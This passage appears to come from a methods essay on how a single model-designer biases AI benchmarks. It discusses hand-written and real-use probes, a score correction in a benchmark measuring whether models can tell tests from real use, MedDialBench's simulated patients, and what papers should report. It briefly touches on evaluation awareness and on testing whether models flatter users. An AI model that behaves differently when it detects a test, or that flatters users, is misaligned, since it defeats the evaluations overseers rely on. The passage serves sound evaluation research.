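Some benchmark builders don't use a model to write the questions. *PS-HalluBench* (2026), a test for false statements about power systems, has 200 questions, all written by hand to keep out models' assumptions. Two team members independently prepared the reference answers and cross-checked them. Writing by hand removes a model's style and any own-family effect, but the questions reflect the engineers who wrote them and the failures they had in mind. Clark's argument about nouns and verbs applies to these engineers too, since they are a small sample of possible authors. Writing questions by hand is also laborious, which keeps such tests small.

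Prompts taken from real use are written by many more people than prompts made for a benchmark. *XYBench* (2026) tests whether models notice that a user is asking for the wrong thing, using questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracts the user's literal request and underlying need from the answers people gave, so a model still affects the test. People who post on such a site also differ from those who ask a chatbot in private. For many dangerous behaviours, natural examples are too rare to use or too sensitive to publish.

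Human-written probes are most useful as a control when people and a designer model write separate versions of the same items. If the targets rank similarly on both versions, the ranking doesn't depend on quirks of model-written text. *SOMA* contains 101 questions written by people, but all of them are about how often a movement is repeated, and Gemini wrote no questions of that kind. A difference in ranking between these questions and the rest could therefore come from the skill being tested rather than from who wrote them.

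### Correcting the scores afterwards

When the tested models have already faced different mixtures of material, a builder may try to correct the scores statistically. *EvalDetectBench*, which measures how well models distinguish tests from real use, corrects for the effect of which model wrote the assistant's side of each transcript. Replacing up to nine of the last messages with text written by the model reading the transcript had not removed this effect, and the original writer still accounted for 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation.

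The correction by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues applies only to the transcripts of real use. It has four steps, repeated for each reader and shown here with invented numbers.

1. Group the transcripts by the author's model family and by type, either chat or work with software tools. Suppose one group has an average score of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, where 1 means that the reader is sure it is seeing a test.
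2. Standardise each score within its group. A transcript with a score of 0.80 is one standard deviation above its group's average, so it becomes +1.
3. Rescale to match the reader's scores for its own family's transcripts. If those have an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20, +1 becomes 0.70.
4. Blend 10% of the new score with 90% of the old one. The result is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.79.

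The group's average moves from 0.70 to 0.68, a tenth of the way to the own-family average. The variance between group averages falls to 0.9², or 81%, of its original value. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues chose a small weight because some groups contain few transcripts, which makes their averages unreliable.

To validate the correction, they compared six readers' results with those on transcripts from each reader's own family, which they treat as the reference. The correction moved the AUROC closer to the reference for all six readers and raised the rank correlation with it from 0.83 to 0.89. With only six readers, putting one adjacent pair in the right order is enough to produce that rise. The correction also produces some of the agreement automatically, because it pulls the scores towards the own-family average.

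The improvement is surprisingly large for such a light correction. AUROC rose by 0.03 to 0.07, and rank correlation reached its full gain by a weight of 5%, then stayed flat until about 45%. This may be because the correction breaks ties. Each score is an average of at most five yes-or-no answers, so a test and a real conversation often get the same score, which AUROC counts as half a success. Changing only the real conversations' scores, even slightly, turns these ties into successes or failures. If most become successes, AUROC rises even if the correction removes little bias. A weight of 0.1% would test this, because it would break the same ties but leave the bias almost unchanged.

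The correction can also remove real differences, including any between the tasks that each family's users bring. Suppose that, in a behavioural benchmark, designer C discovers a weakness that only target Y has. Standardising Y's scores within each designer's probes would pull its high failure rate on C's probes towards its rate on the others, just as it would if the high rate came from bias. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues call their method a pragmatic correction without known error bounds, and a benchmark builder who gives every target the same probes doesn't need it.

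### What one designer can still support

Many benchmarks will continue to use one designer, and some of their claims don't need a second designer. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) tested five models as doctors, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing every patient. Some patients cooperated, while others withheld facts, invented symptoms or behaved badly in other ways. Each model faced 17 kinds of patient in each of 85 medical cases, for a total of 7,225 conversations.

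| Doctor | Cooperative patient | Withholds facts | Invents symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% | 76.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4% | 74.1% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 68.2% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1% | 62.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4% | 63.5% | 49.4% |

The figures are the share of correct diagnoses. They show that a patient who invents symptoms can mislead all five models, because one designer producing this effect is enough to prove it possible.

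The claim that inventing symptoms does more harm than withholding facts is less secure. Inventing symptoms causes drops 1.7 to 3.4 times as large, and this holds for all five doctors. Comparing each doctor with itself also cancels anything about Opus that makes all its patients harder or easier. But Opus designed the patients for every doctor, and it may be better at designing patients who invent symptoms than patients who withhold facts.

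The pilot tests give some reason to worry about this. Luo and colleagues chose Opus because it carried out all nine instructed behaviours in a trial case, while Qwen3-Max managed six, Gemini 3 Pro five and GPT-5.1 two. GPT-5.1 withheld facts but did little else. If it had played the patient, withholding facts might have looked more harmful than inventing them, but only because the patient would have invented few. A later check of 100 conversations found that Opus nearly always followed its instructions. That rules out gross failures to act the part, but Opus may still have performed some behaviours better than others.

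Accuracy levels and close rankings have the least support. The average accuracy of 40.2% with a patient who both invents and withholds information is specific to this patient model and these scripts. Gemini leads with cooperative patients and GPT-5.4 with those who invent information, but GPT-5.4's lead is only three cases out of 85. Luo and colleagues used an older Claude model as the patient to avoid overlap with the doctor models, but one of the doctors, Claude Opus 4.6, is from the same family. They acknowledge that their findings describe robustness as elicited by one particular patient model.

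### The case for keeping one fixed designer

Luo and colleagues kept a single patient so that differences between doctors wouldn't be mixed up with differences between patients. This is a good reason, and the pilot strengthens it, because adding GPT-5.1 for variety would have introduced patients who ignored their instructions, making every doctor look more robust. A fixed designer is also cheaper and keeps scores comparable from year to year. A consistent test may be more useful than a representative one to a developer checking whether a new version flatters users more than the old one.

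However, keeping the same designer can repeat the same error every year. If the designer is unusually effective against one model family, that family will look worse each time, and the result will seem more trustworthy because it is stable. The designer must also be one that nobody else can change or retire, which favours an open-weight model, because the builder can keep a copy.

A builder can combine the two approaches by keeping the fixed designer for the main series and running a second, properly tuned one on the most important comparisons. In *MedDialBench*, repeating only the three conditions in the table would take 1,275 conversations, or 18% of the original number. If inventing symptoms still did more harm than withholding facts, the main finding would be much stronger. If not, Luo and colleagues would know that the finding depends on the patient.

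### What a paper should report

Readers can judge a benchmark's dependence on its designer only if the paper gives them enough information:

- The exact version and settings of every model that contributed to the probes, at every stage. *MedDialBench* names the model that played the patients and the one that extracted the facts of each case, but says only that "an LLM" wrote the behavioural scripts.
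- The full instructions, and which designer the builder tuned them for. *DevBench* releases all 36 of its prompts and gave the same ones to each designer.
- The number of rejected probes, by designer and by reason, including the designer's refusals. Of the 2,052 candidates for *DevBench*, 89 failed automatic checks, 41 were too similar to public benchmarks, and human reviewers rejected 122. The share that survived was between 87.3% and 88.0% for each designer.
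- Every target's results on every designer's probes, with the number of probes and a margin of error. The inconsistencies in *PolicyLLM* are visible only because the paper published such a table.
- Which claims the builder tested with another designer, and how large a change the test could have detected. If a second designer reproduced the ranking, the paper should say whether the failure rates and the most effective kinds of pressure also held, or whether they still rest on the original designer alone.
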